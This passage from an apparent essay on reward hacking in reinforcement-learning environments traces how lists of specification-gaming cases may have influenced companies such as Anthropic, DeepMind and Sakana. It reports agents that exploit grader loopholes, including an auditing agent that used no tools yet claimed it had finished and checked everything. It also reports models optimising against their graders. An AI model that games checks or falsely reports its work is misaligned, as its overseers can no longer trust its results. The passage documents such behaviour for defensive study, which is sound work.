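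Several interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails. But those few successes could come from exploits. A task that nobody can solve honestly but that has a loophole in its grader would then look suitably hard.

Other builders describe learning from their own failures. Auriel W's *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* draws on years of reading records of what models did, including work on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini. Centific, which sells training environments, audits them with an agent that tries to do as little as possible. On one office task, an honest agent used its tools 75 times, while the auditing agent used none and wrote that it had finished and checked everything. This resembles Weimer's question about the empty program,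 though the company may not have known of it.

Sakana's Robert Lange and colleagues cite none of the lists, but they had a closer connection to the old cases through Jeff Clune, who helped compile the 2018 collection of evolutionary anecdotes and had already written a paper with Lange. It is unclear whether Lange and Clune ever discussed the GenProg story.

A missing citation is weak evidence that the lists had no influence, because engineers rarely cite the source of a precaution such as locking a file. The lists' influence may have spread through researchers who changed jobs. Jonathan Uesato, who co-wrote DeepMind's 2020 post, later worked on Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking in its own training. By 2026, according to *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, the danger that a model will learn to reach its grader and optimise against it had become "the standard story". The same post quotes Anthropic's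 Sara Price as saying that the company's main defence was to strengthen its environments.
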